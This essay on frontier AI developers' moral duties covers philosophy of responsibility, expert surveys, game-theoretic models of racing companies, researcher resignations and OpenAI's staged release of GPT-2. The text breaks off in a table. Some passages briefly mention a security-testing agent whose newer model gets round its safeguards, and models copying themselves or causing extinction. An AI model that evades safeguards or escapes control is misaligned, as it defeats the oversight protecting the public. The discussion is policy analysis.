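# The responsibility of frontier AI developers for the foreseeable consequences of their systems

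## What developers are said to owe the public, and why this is disputed

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks that nobody listed in advance. The same model can draft a letter, write software, answer a medical question and, as an "agent", carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Other companies build products on these models, so a flaw or a dangerous ability in a single model can turn up in thousands of places at once.

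People disagree about whether a frontier AI developer owes the public anything beyond obeying the law. Those who think it does tend to speak of a single "responsibility", but the word covers at least three duties.

- The duty to explain is the duty to tell the public in advance what effects a system is likely to have, and how sure the developer is. The leaflet in a box of painkillers does this job for the manufacturer when it lists the side effects and how common they are.
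- The duty of precaution is the duty to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a system in order to reduce foreseeable harm. A landlord who has the gas boiler checked before the tenants move in is taking a precaution.
- The duty to answer for harm is the duty to accept blame, pay compensation or repair damage afterwards. A driver who scrapes a parked car leaves a phone number and pays for the paint.

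A company can meet one of these and fail another, as when a drug maker prints an honest leaflet for a drug it should never have sold. Philosophers make similar distinctions. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI tools that support human decisions, separates accountability, which concerns blame and sanctions for misconduct, from answerability. Moral accountability and legal liability can also exist without each other, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out, so a developer may be morally accountable for harm that no court would make it pay for.

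### The case for responsibility

The argument that developers carry these duties rests on four premises.

1. The developer decides whether, when and in what form a model goes out.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone outside the company, and knows it sooner.
3. The developer profits from the release.
4. The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it and are in no position to judge it.

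The duty to explain rests mostly on developers knowing more than the public. A person who knows of a danger owes a warning to people who cannot see it, even if that person did not create it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also grounds the duty in the position of the people affected, arguing that whoever acts on others is answerable to them and owes them reasons. Coeckelbergh is discussing the decisions of automated systems, such as an autopilot. Asking developers to forecast what a whole technology will do to society is a larger demand, but it rests on the same ground.

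The duty to take precautions rests on the developer's control over the release and the public's lack of consent. While only the developer holds a model, nobody else can delay its release. The duty to answer for harm rests on profit, since a company that keeps the gains and leaves the losses to strangers has created what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. An earlier dispute about YouTube raised the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) recounts how an Italian court convicted three Google executives over a video of students assaulting a disabled person, which Google took down two months after the upload. (An appeal court later acquitted them.) Critics of the conviction said that no platform could realistically approve every upload, while its defenders thought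 it immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage that resulted from a profitable business.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has given the premise about consent its fullest treatment. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising canal bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the model GPT-5. In that case the probabilities are unknown and the stakes far larger on both sides, but the relevant difference here is that the driver asked the passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people a catastrophe would affect.

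Häggström does not think it would work to require developers to get everyone's informed consent, as doctors must get a patient's. If every person had a veto, any project that affects many people would stop, and so would most technical progress. If people have no veto, the arrangement is not informed consent, because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström instead proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand the subject. He thought neither condition held when he wrote in August 2025.

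Voters cannot become well informed about systems that only their makers have examined, so obtaining consent democratically requires developers to have already met their duty to explain. Until the public has consented, Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He puts the current risk of existential catastrophe in double-digit percentages, though he grants that others can contest this estimate. The point about consent would hold even if the risk were much lower, since he expects even a successful outcome to wreak havoc in the labour market.

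Häggström also calculates how precaution could fail if developers applied a risk limit to each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If each model instead carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Several companies each releasing several models could plausibly reach that number, so the combined risk could be unacceptable even if each developer found the risk of its own next release acceptable.

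A developer does know the most about its system, and knows it earliest, but it may still know rather little, as Häggström's own material suggests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research into such risks. Users then kept finding new abilities in the model for months.

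### Control, knowledge and many hands

The question of how much a developer must know before anyone can hold it responsible is an old one applied to AI. Coeckelbergh traces the usual answer to Aristotle, who set two conditions for responsibility. Under the control condition, the action must originate in the agent, who could have done otherwise. Under the knowledge condition, the agent must know what he or she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to choose as a separate condition. The argument from competition, that a developer cannot be expected to bear costs for the public's sake that its rivals do not bear, rests on this third condition.

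According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, loss of control excuses an agent only if recklessness did not cause it, and ignorance only if negligence did not cause it. The knowledge condition also covers what an agent could reasonably be expected to know, a point that *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* makes about doctors who use diagnostic software. This is why most statements of developers' duties use the word "foreseeable". Courts have their own test of foreseeability, but here a foreseeable consequence is one that a competent developer could have expected at the time of release, in kind if not in detail.

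Standards of competence change with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, in the early days of the internet. It spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable because so little was known about worms then, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, each incident involving language models has left their developers with less excuse for not foreseeing the next.

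A more radical worry is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Makers traditionally answer for defects in their products. But if a machine learns and acts in ways its maker could not foresee or control, the maker lacks the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies this argument to AI agents and restates Matthias's choice between banning such machines and living with harms for which nobody is responsible. The choice seems less strict if the maker knew that the system was unpredictable. A company that releases a system knowing this has full control over the decision to release it, so it can be to blame for taking the risk, even though it may not be to blame for the particular accident.

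Even where the conditions hold, they may hold for many people at once, which is known as the problem of many hands. Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the failings of those involved might not have been fatal without the other events. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. The claim about frontier developers avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns companies, and a company is one party however many engineers worked on the model. But parties outside the company may also share responsibility. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in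 2018, Coeckelbergh's candidates for responsibility included the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the trial.

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a way to assign responsibility for harms that arise from acts which are each morally neutral. If Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that they meant to cause *C*. If responsibility depends only on intentions, nobody is responsible for *C*, however bad it is. Floridi's alternative, distributed moral responsibility, starts from the condition of those affected and works backwards through the network, assigning full responsibility to every agent who causally contributed, whatever that agent intended. The assignment holds "by default and overridably", so an agent can rebut it. His legal model is strict liability,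 under which a party pays for harm without proof of fault.

On this view, a frontier developer is responsible for nearly everything its models help to bring about, and that breadth is a problem. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe a tool-maker who builds an agent for testing computer security and gives it the best safeguards available at the time. Later, the user swaps in a newer language model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the new model gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. They argue that holding the tool-maker responsible would backdate accountability to a time when the conditions for it did not exist. They concede that the tool-maker still contributed causally and may keep some duties that come with the role, but they argue that the basis for blame is weaker.

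The objection seems right about blame, but it doesn't rule out compensation, since people often pay for damage that was nobody's fault. The example is also a weaker defence for frontier developers than for tool-makers, because one of the two parties who change the model in it is the model's provider, as a frontier developer would be. Krook goes beyond compensation and would create strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. The charge of backdating is strongest against these offences because they punish without fault.

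Coeckelbergh makes the more practical complaint that distributed responsibility does not specify how to divide the burden. Contributions are hard to trace, some parties contributed more than others, and several will have an interest in misdescribing their part.

### Three objections

Defenders of the developers say that nobody can predict the uses of a general technology, because people constantly use tools, especially language models, in ways their designers never imagined. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model to a knife. The expert wrote that if manufacturers are held more responsible than users for knife crime, they will end up making blunt knives, while determined criminals will switch to clubs.

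The usual reply is that a company which forecasts benefits cannot plead ignorance of harms. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both published sketches of a society transformed by AI, and Häggström cites them as evidence of what the companies expect. On this view, a company that can predict that much can also give some account of who will be worse off. The reply has limits, because a developer aims at the benefits and can test for them, while many harms depend on what strangers decide to do. A company could also avoid inconsistency by treating its promised benefits as guesses too, but it would then owe the public that admission.

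Better evidence that developers foresee harm comes from their own safety documents. In 2023 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models before release, listed four areas of danger: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. Anthropic and Google have similar documents. A developer that tests for a kind of harm has foreseen that harm, even if the developer cannot predict who will suffer it or when. The premise that those exposed cannot judge the risk holds for a new model but not for a knife, because every buyer knows what a knife can do.

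A second defence is that users, deployers (the firms that put a model into a product) and governments share the blame, which is true. The expert who gave the knife example thought users should be more responsible than developers for discriminatory results. Another complained that colleagues treated users as "clueless victims" when, in that expert's view, most toxic content comes from users prodding the model. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, instead argues that the public cannot rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent catastrophe.

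A developer's share of responsibility does not necessarily shrink when others are also at fault, because responsibility is not a fixed sum. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests assigning different kinds of responsibility to different parties. The company that designed a weapon might owe compensation to the victims, while the commander who deployed it might lose his career. In the case of AI, a user who commits fraud deserves punishment, the deployer should have checked its customers, and the developer still owed a warning that the model was good at fraud. The duty to explain is particularly hard to pass on to deployers and users, because they lack the necessary knowledge.

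The remaining, more fundamental objection is that private firms have no mandate to decide for society. A company that withholds a model for the public's good, or decides how much risk the public should run, is governing people who did not elect it. Some of the unease comes from inside the industry. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that Amodei was uneasy about private control and suggested joint governance rather than control by government alone.

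Lacking a mandate gives developers a reason to do less under only one duty, that of precaution. A company without a mandate should not decide alone which risks are acceptable, and this counts against some precautions, above all when a firm picks who may use a powerful system. It counts at least as much against release, which also decides something for society and is harder to reverse. Telling the public what a model is likely to do takes no authority from elected bodies and gives them information they need to exercise it. They may not welcome this. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, had come to see them as a political liability and wanted them to say less. Politicians' annoyance is a poor guide to what the public is owed, but it means that candour can harm a company politically as well as commercially.

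### Whom the experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about responsibility. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals, and each expert rated only the risks within their expertise.

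On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same ratings for most of them, while affected stakeholders (members of the public, consumers and employees) received medians of 2 to 3. The ratings for exposure to harm were almost the reverse. Users and affected stakeholders scored 4 to 5, developers typically 3 to 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data about 2.

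Most of the people the experts expect to prevent harm are not the ones who will suffer it. Saeri and colleagues note that this is normal. Passengers do not inspect aircraft, for example, and patients do not run drug trials. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability expose the responsible party to consequences if it fails to prevent harm, but for AI such mechanisms are new or missing. The researchers also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none ends up holding it.

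A survey like this can show that support for developer responsibility is not a fringe opinion among people who study the risks, and that most of them do not see it as an alternative to government responsibility, but it cannot show that they are right. Better data might settle who is exposed to which risks, but Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative". The panel is also skewed. Many members work on AI risk for a living, some put themselves forward, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

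The ratings are also hard to interpret because the researchers defined responsibility as a blend of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected a single rating for all three. An expert who gave developers a 5 may have meant that developers ought to act, or only that nobody else could. The question was also about "addressing" risks, which comes closest to the duty of precaution, so the ratings give little indication of whether developers should publish forecasts or pay for damage.

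The high scores for both developers and governments also let each shift responsibility to the other. Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Barack Obama, complained in September 2026 that the leaders of AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace, and both invoke a race with China (Rhodes, 2026, *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*). The historian Niall Ferguson described a similar pattern within government, writing that the US administration resisted the states' initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress" (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Three days after Rhodes wrote, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*), the text leaves audits to the companies' own boards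 and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Rhodes calls the powerlessness an illusion. He writes that people including Amodei have discussed workable rules for years, such as standard safety tests before release and compulsory reports of worrying incidents. If governments will not act, he argues, the companies should agree among themselves to slow down. His case is stronger for disclosure than for slowing down. A company can publish what it expects its own models to do without permission from Congress or assurance about China, but if it slows down alone, it may lose its customers to a company that does not.

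## The argument from competition: if we hold back, someone else will not

Developers' main defence is that if they held back, they would lose out to less careful rivals, and many of their staff sincerely believe this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, on why companies keep building a technology they believe could cause human extinction. Speaking in a personal capacity, Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them."

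This argument from competition comes in three versions, which need different answers.

The futility version of the argument is that the harm will happen whatever the company does, so holding back would achieve nothing. A shopkeeper reasons this way when he sells fireworks to a child because the shop next door would sell them anyway. In policy terms, the claim is that the release carries no marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, measured against a stated baseline.

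In one version of this argument, holding back makes things worse because a careful company that falls behind loses its influence to a less careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also wrote that building it too fast is reckless. He describes Anthropic's middle way as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals begin to compete on safety too.

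In the unfairness version of the argument, restraint might do some good, but nobody should have to accept a burden that their rivals avoid. A café owner who pays for a clean kitchen could make the same complaint about a rival café that doesn't.

A company cannot excuse the same release by claiming both that holding back would be futile and that it would be a sacrifice. If a rival would do exactly the same harm, it makes no difference who builds the system, but the sacrifice argument depends on that making a great deal of difference.

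### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and spend months on extra testing, or be hasty and skip it. The payoffs below are invented and stand for whatever the companies value, such as profit or market share.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A is hasty | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

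If B is careful, A gets 10 from haste and 8 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 5 from haste and 3 from care. A gets 2 more from haste whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both rush and get 5 each when they could have had 8. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or stupid. Economists call it a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if all cooperated.

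A penalty above 2 for rushing makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose a fine, a lost contract or a court award reduces the hasty company's payoff by 3. Rushing alone then brings in 7, less than the 8 from care, and rushing alongside a hasty rival brings in 2, less than the 3 from taking care while the rival rushes. Both companies would choose care and get 8 each, and neither would pay the penalty. So even a selfish company has a reason to ask for such a rule, provided the rule also binds its rival.

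Meeting the duty to explain puts a company at a different disadvantage. Suppose now that both companies release on the same day with the same safeguards, and each chooses only whether to publish an honest account of its model's likely effects.

| | B explains | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A explains | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 7.2, B gets 8.5 |
| A stays silent | A gets 8.5, B gets 7.2 | A gets 7.7, B gets 7.7 |

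The structure is the same, but silence yields only 0.5 more, so any penalty above 0.5 outweighs the gain. A modest fine or some bad press might be enough.

The size of the real gap depends on what the company has to disclose. Publication can give away trade secrets and damage the company's reputation, and a written admission that it foresaw a harm is useful to anyone who later sues it. A company that expected its model to ruin some of its own customers might find silence worth much more than 0.5. Trade secrets are a fair reason to leave out some details. Damage to reputation and the risk of lawsuits are weaker excuses, since they arise because customers and courts learn something they needed to know.

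There is some evidence that developers can speak candidly about large, uncertain dangers without much damage to their business. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, in the same week that two of its senior researchers were discussing human extinction in public. Candour about a specific harm with identifiable victims would probably damage a developer's business more.

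Neither table includes the public's losses. If hasty releases cause outsiders a loss of 100, the companies' payoffs stay the same, because the loss is an externality. A penalty of 3 would be enough to change the companies' behaviour in this example, but it would not compensate anyone for that loss. Cooperation between companies is also not always good for the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. An agreement to be careful is defensible only because haste harms people outside the agreement.

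### A race with several teams

In the game above, A doesn't know or care how close B is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which it matters how close the rivals are. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
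2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.
4. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

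The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so expects to lose less from the same cut, and safety falls.

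If every team knows every capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. It can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by *e*, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking bigger risks to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks. In the remaining case, where teams know only their own capability, weak teams take larger risks than strong ones.

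Setting *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1 in the researchers' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both usually raise the danger here, while lower enmity reduces it. With two teams that know everything, halving *e* cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. And when enmity and *μ* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

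The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finishing line, whereas actual developers release one system after another, and it leaves out any harm that falls only on outsiders. But the effect of enmity is a problem for the sacrifice version. A company that thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe has an *e* close to 1, and in the model such companies take the fewest precautions. If several companies each sincerely believe that the others are irresponsible, the belief makes all of them more dangerous. A company that joins to be the careful one also adds another team to the race.

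The finding about knowledge does little to weaken the duty to explain, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is about how close the runner-up is. Rivals learn little about that from a forecast of who will lose work because of a system, or from a description of what its safeguards fail to stop. They learn more from detailed results of tests of a system's abilities, which is a reason to show some of those results to a regulator or an outside evaluator before, or instead of, publishing them.

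### What makes cooperation likelier

Three researchers then at OpenAI studied how companies might escape a race of this kind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a condition that can be applied to the two-company game. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. Care is the better choice for a company if

8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*).

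The left side is always 2 less than the right, even if *p* is 1, so with these payoffs trust cannot make care the better choice. Trust starts to matter once something else makes rushing less profitable. For example, if customers leave a company that rushes alone, so that it gets 7 instead of 10, care is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the game. Companies are more inclined to be careful if they trust each other to be careful (raising *p*), if they gain more when both are careful (raising the 8), if a careful company loses less to a hasty rival (raising the 3), if a company gains less by rushing alone (lowering the 10), and if both are worse off when both rush (lowering the 5).

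Repetition also strengthens the incentive to cooperate. If B responds to A's rushing by rushing every release from then on, A gains 2 once and loses 3 at every later release. This threat works only if B can see what A did and there are later releases. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

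They suggest four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict, doing joint research on safety, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies for meeting high standards or penalizing them for falling short. Openness builds trust because it lets companies check one another's conduct. They do not recommend complete openness, since some information is private or dangerous. This fits the race model if companies are open about their precautions and more guarded about exactly how capable their systems are.

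Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues credit much of this to regulation and liability, which Saeri and colleagues called new or missing for AI. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Liability also has limits. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the very worst outcomes.

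Even in regulated industries, companies can profit from cutting corners. *If Anyone Builds It*, a website on the dangers of superintelligence, gives two examples in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing played down flaws in the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies are still very large. A penalty must be both likely and large to outweigh the gain from haste.

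### Does it matter who does the harm?

Philosophers discussed the futility version long before anyone applied it to AI. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that this argument would excuse a great deal, including working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do it. He also thinks the argument is hard to refute for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

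Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the argument. The philosopher David Lyons argued that the question must include every relevant fact about the case. The question then becomes "what if everyone took such a job when an equally able person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing would change.

Glover's own answer begins with harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total. This applies to many of the harms people expect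 from AI, such as a gradual loss of trust in what they read online. Each developer that contributes to that loss is responsible for its share, even though the share may be impossible to detect.

Glover then considers the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses could do something more useful, and the refusal may make the work less respectable among colleagues. A small act can also start a spiral, as when a few people sell a currency, confidence drops and more people sell. Glover admits that these effects may be too weak to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to feed, whereas a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could have an enormous effect. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell's position, because its few rivals all watch it and each release puts pressure on them to follow. Even if a rival would release a similar model six months later,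 those months could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

Still, in some cases one party's restraint really would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. For Parfit, an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. By the same reasoning, if three companies' models all help the same fraudsters, none of the companies can excuse itself by pointing to the other two.

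Parfit's answer gives less support to unilateral restraint, which means holding back without assurance that rivals will do the same. The victim still dies if only one gunman lowers his weapon. The answer more clearly implies that each company should help pay for the damage and support a rule that stops them all.

Bernard Williams gives the classic example of the sacrifice version in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with small children who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will probably go to someone keener who will push the work forward faster. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks he would be right to refuse, because a morality that requires people to set aside their deepest commitments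 whenever doing so would produce better consequences attacks their integrity.

Glover answers Williams with another of Williams's examples, in which a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. Someone who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people die who could have been saved. We may admire the refuser's character and still think the decision wrong. If Glover is right about people, a company can hardly dismiss the sacrifice version by appealing to its integrity, and has to look at the facts.

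Those facts are less favourable to a developer than to George. George has been told who will replace him, while a developer has to guess how its rivals would behave and has a financial interest in thinking badly of them. George could also take the job and work slowly, but a developer that wants to keep its influence has to keep up with its rivals, so it must do much of what it fears they will do.

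Glover's discussion of fairness also reverses the unfairness version of the argument. If one person stops pushing a car, the others have to push harder and can legitimately complain. In the two-company game, the hasty company is the one that stops pushing, and it cuts its careful rival's payoff from 8 to 3. The careful company has a grievance against that rival, and against a government that allows it, but not against the public. Similarly, a haulier whose competitors skip their brake checks may not skip its own and leave other drivers to take the risk. Some developers nevertheless include a version of this complaint in their safety policies, in clauses that let them relax a safeguard if a rival does without it.

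None of the three versions weakens the duty to explain much. The futility version does not apply because a rival cannot give the warning that this company owes about its own model. The sacrifice version would apply only if being honest made the company lose its place at the frontier. Amodei's plan for slowing development is consistent with this, because Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators in, while limits on the pace of progress depend on other companies and governments.

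### Staying at a frontier company or leaving it

In September 2026 George's choice became a public argument among AI researchers. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the training of models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but accepted the sacrifice version of the argument: they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. He also urged researchers not to accept the futility version, that "it's happening anyway", as a reason to put their heads down.

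Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one. His figure is a personal judgement about a risk nobody can measure, but it is not an eccentric one. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

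Coxon's more damaging claim concerns the duty to explain. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but are more frightened in private. If he is right, the public has been getting a milder forecast than the companies' own experts believe, and competition is a poor excuse for that.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) blames competition for pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton had left the team two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) notes that each American company claims to be the only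 one that would use the technology morally. He rejects both that argument and the one about China because he thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less who wins, and the sacrifice version of the argument loses most of its force. Bengio has an interest here, since he was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory he founded.

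He concedes that there are reasons to stay, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Some people have joined knowing the risks. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a charitable funder, where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic would presumably have filled that job anyway, and it may matter a good deal who does it. Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can stay and still speak out, and their confirmation carried weight because they worked there.

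Whether an employee should stay depends largely on the job. A safety researcher whose replacement would care less is in George's position, and may do more good by staying. This is harder to say of someone who makes the models more capable, since doing that work well speeds up the race. Bengio would add that even safety work can contribute to the next release. An employee may also be right to stay at a company that is acting wrongly, just as George could be right to take the job even though the laboratory's research would remain unacceptable.

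A resignation can have effects well beyond the vacancy it creates. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, helped by company leaders' own calls for a slowdown. Coxon had nothing like Bertrand Russell's prominence when he resigned, which suggests that Glover's obscure scientist may have more influence than he thinks.

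## Withholding a system and saying why: GPT-2 in 2019 and the cryptography findings of 2026

A researcher who resigns can warn the public about an industry, but only the company can withhold a system or finding and explain what it fears release would cause. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly did the same with mathematical findings about the encryption that protects the internet.

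### What OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), that about half the samples were reasonable on common subjects such as Brexit, and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

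In 2019, AI researchers normally published their models. OpenAI released a paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It expected people to use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing messages. It admitted that it was unsure the decision was right and that some researchers could already build the same thing. It hoped to limit the number of copies at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

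MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May and adopted a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
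| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and the final report |

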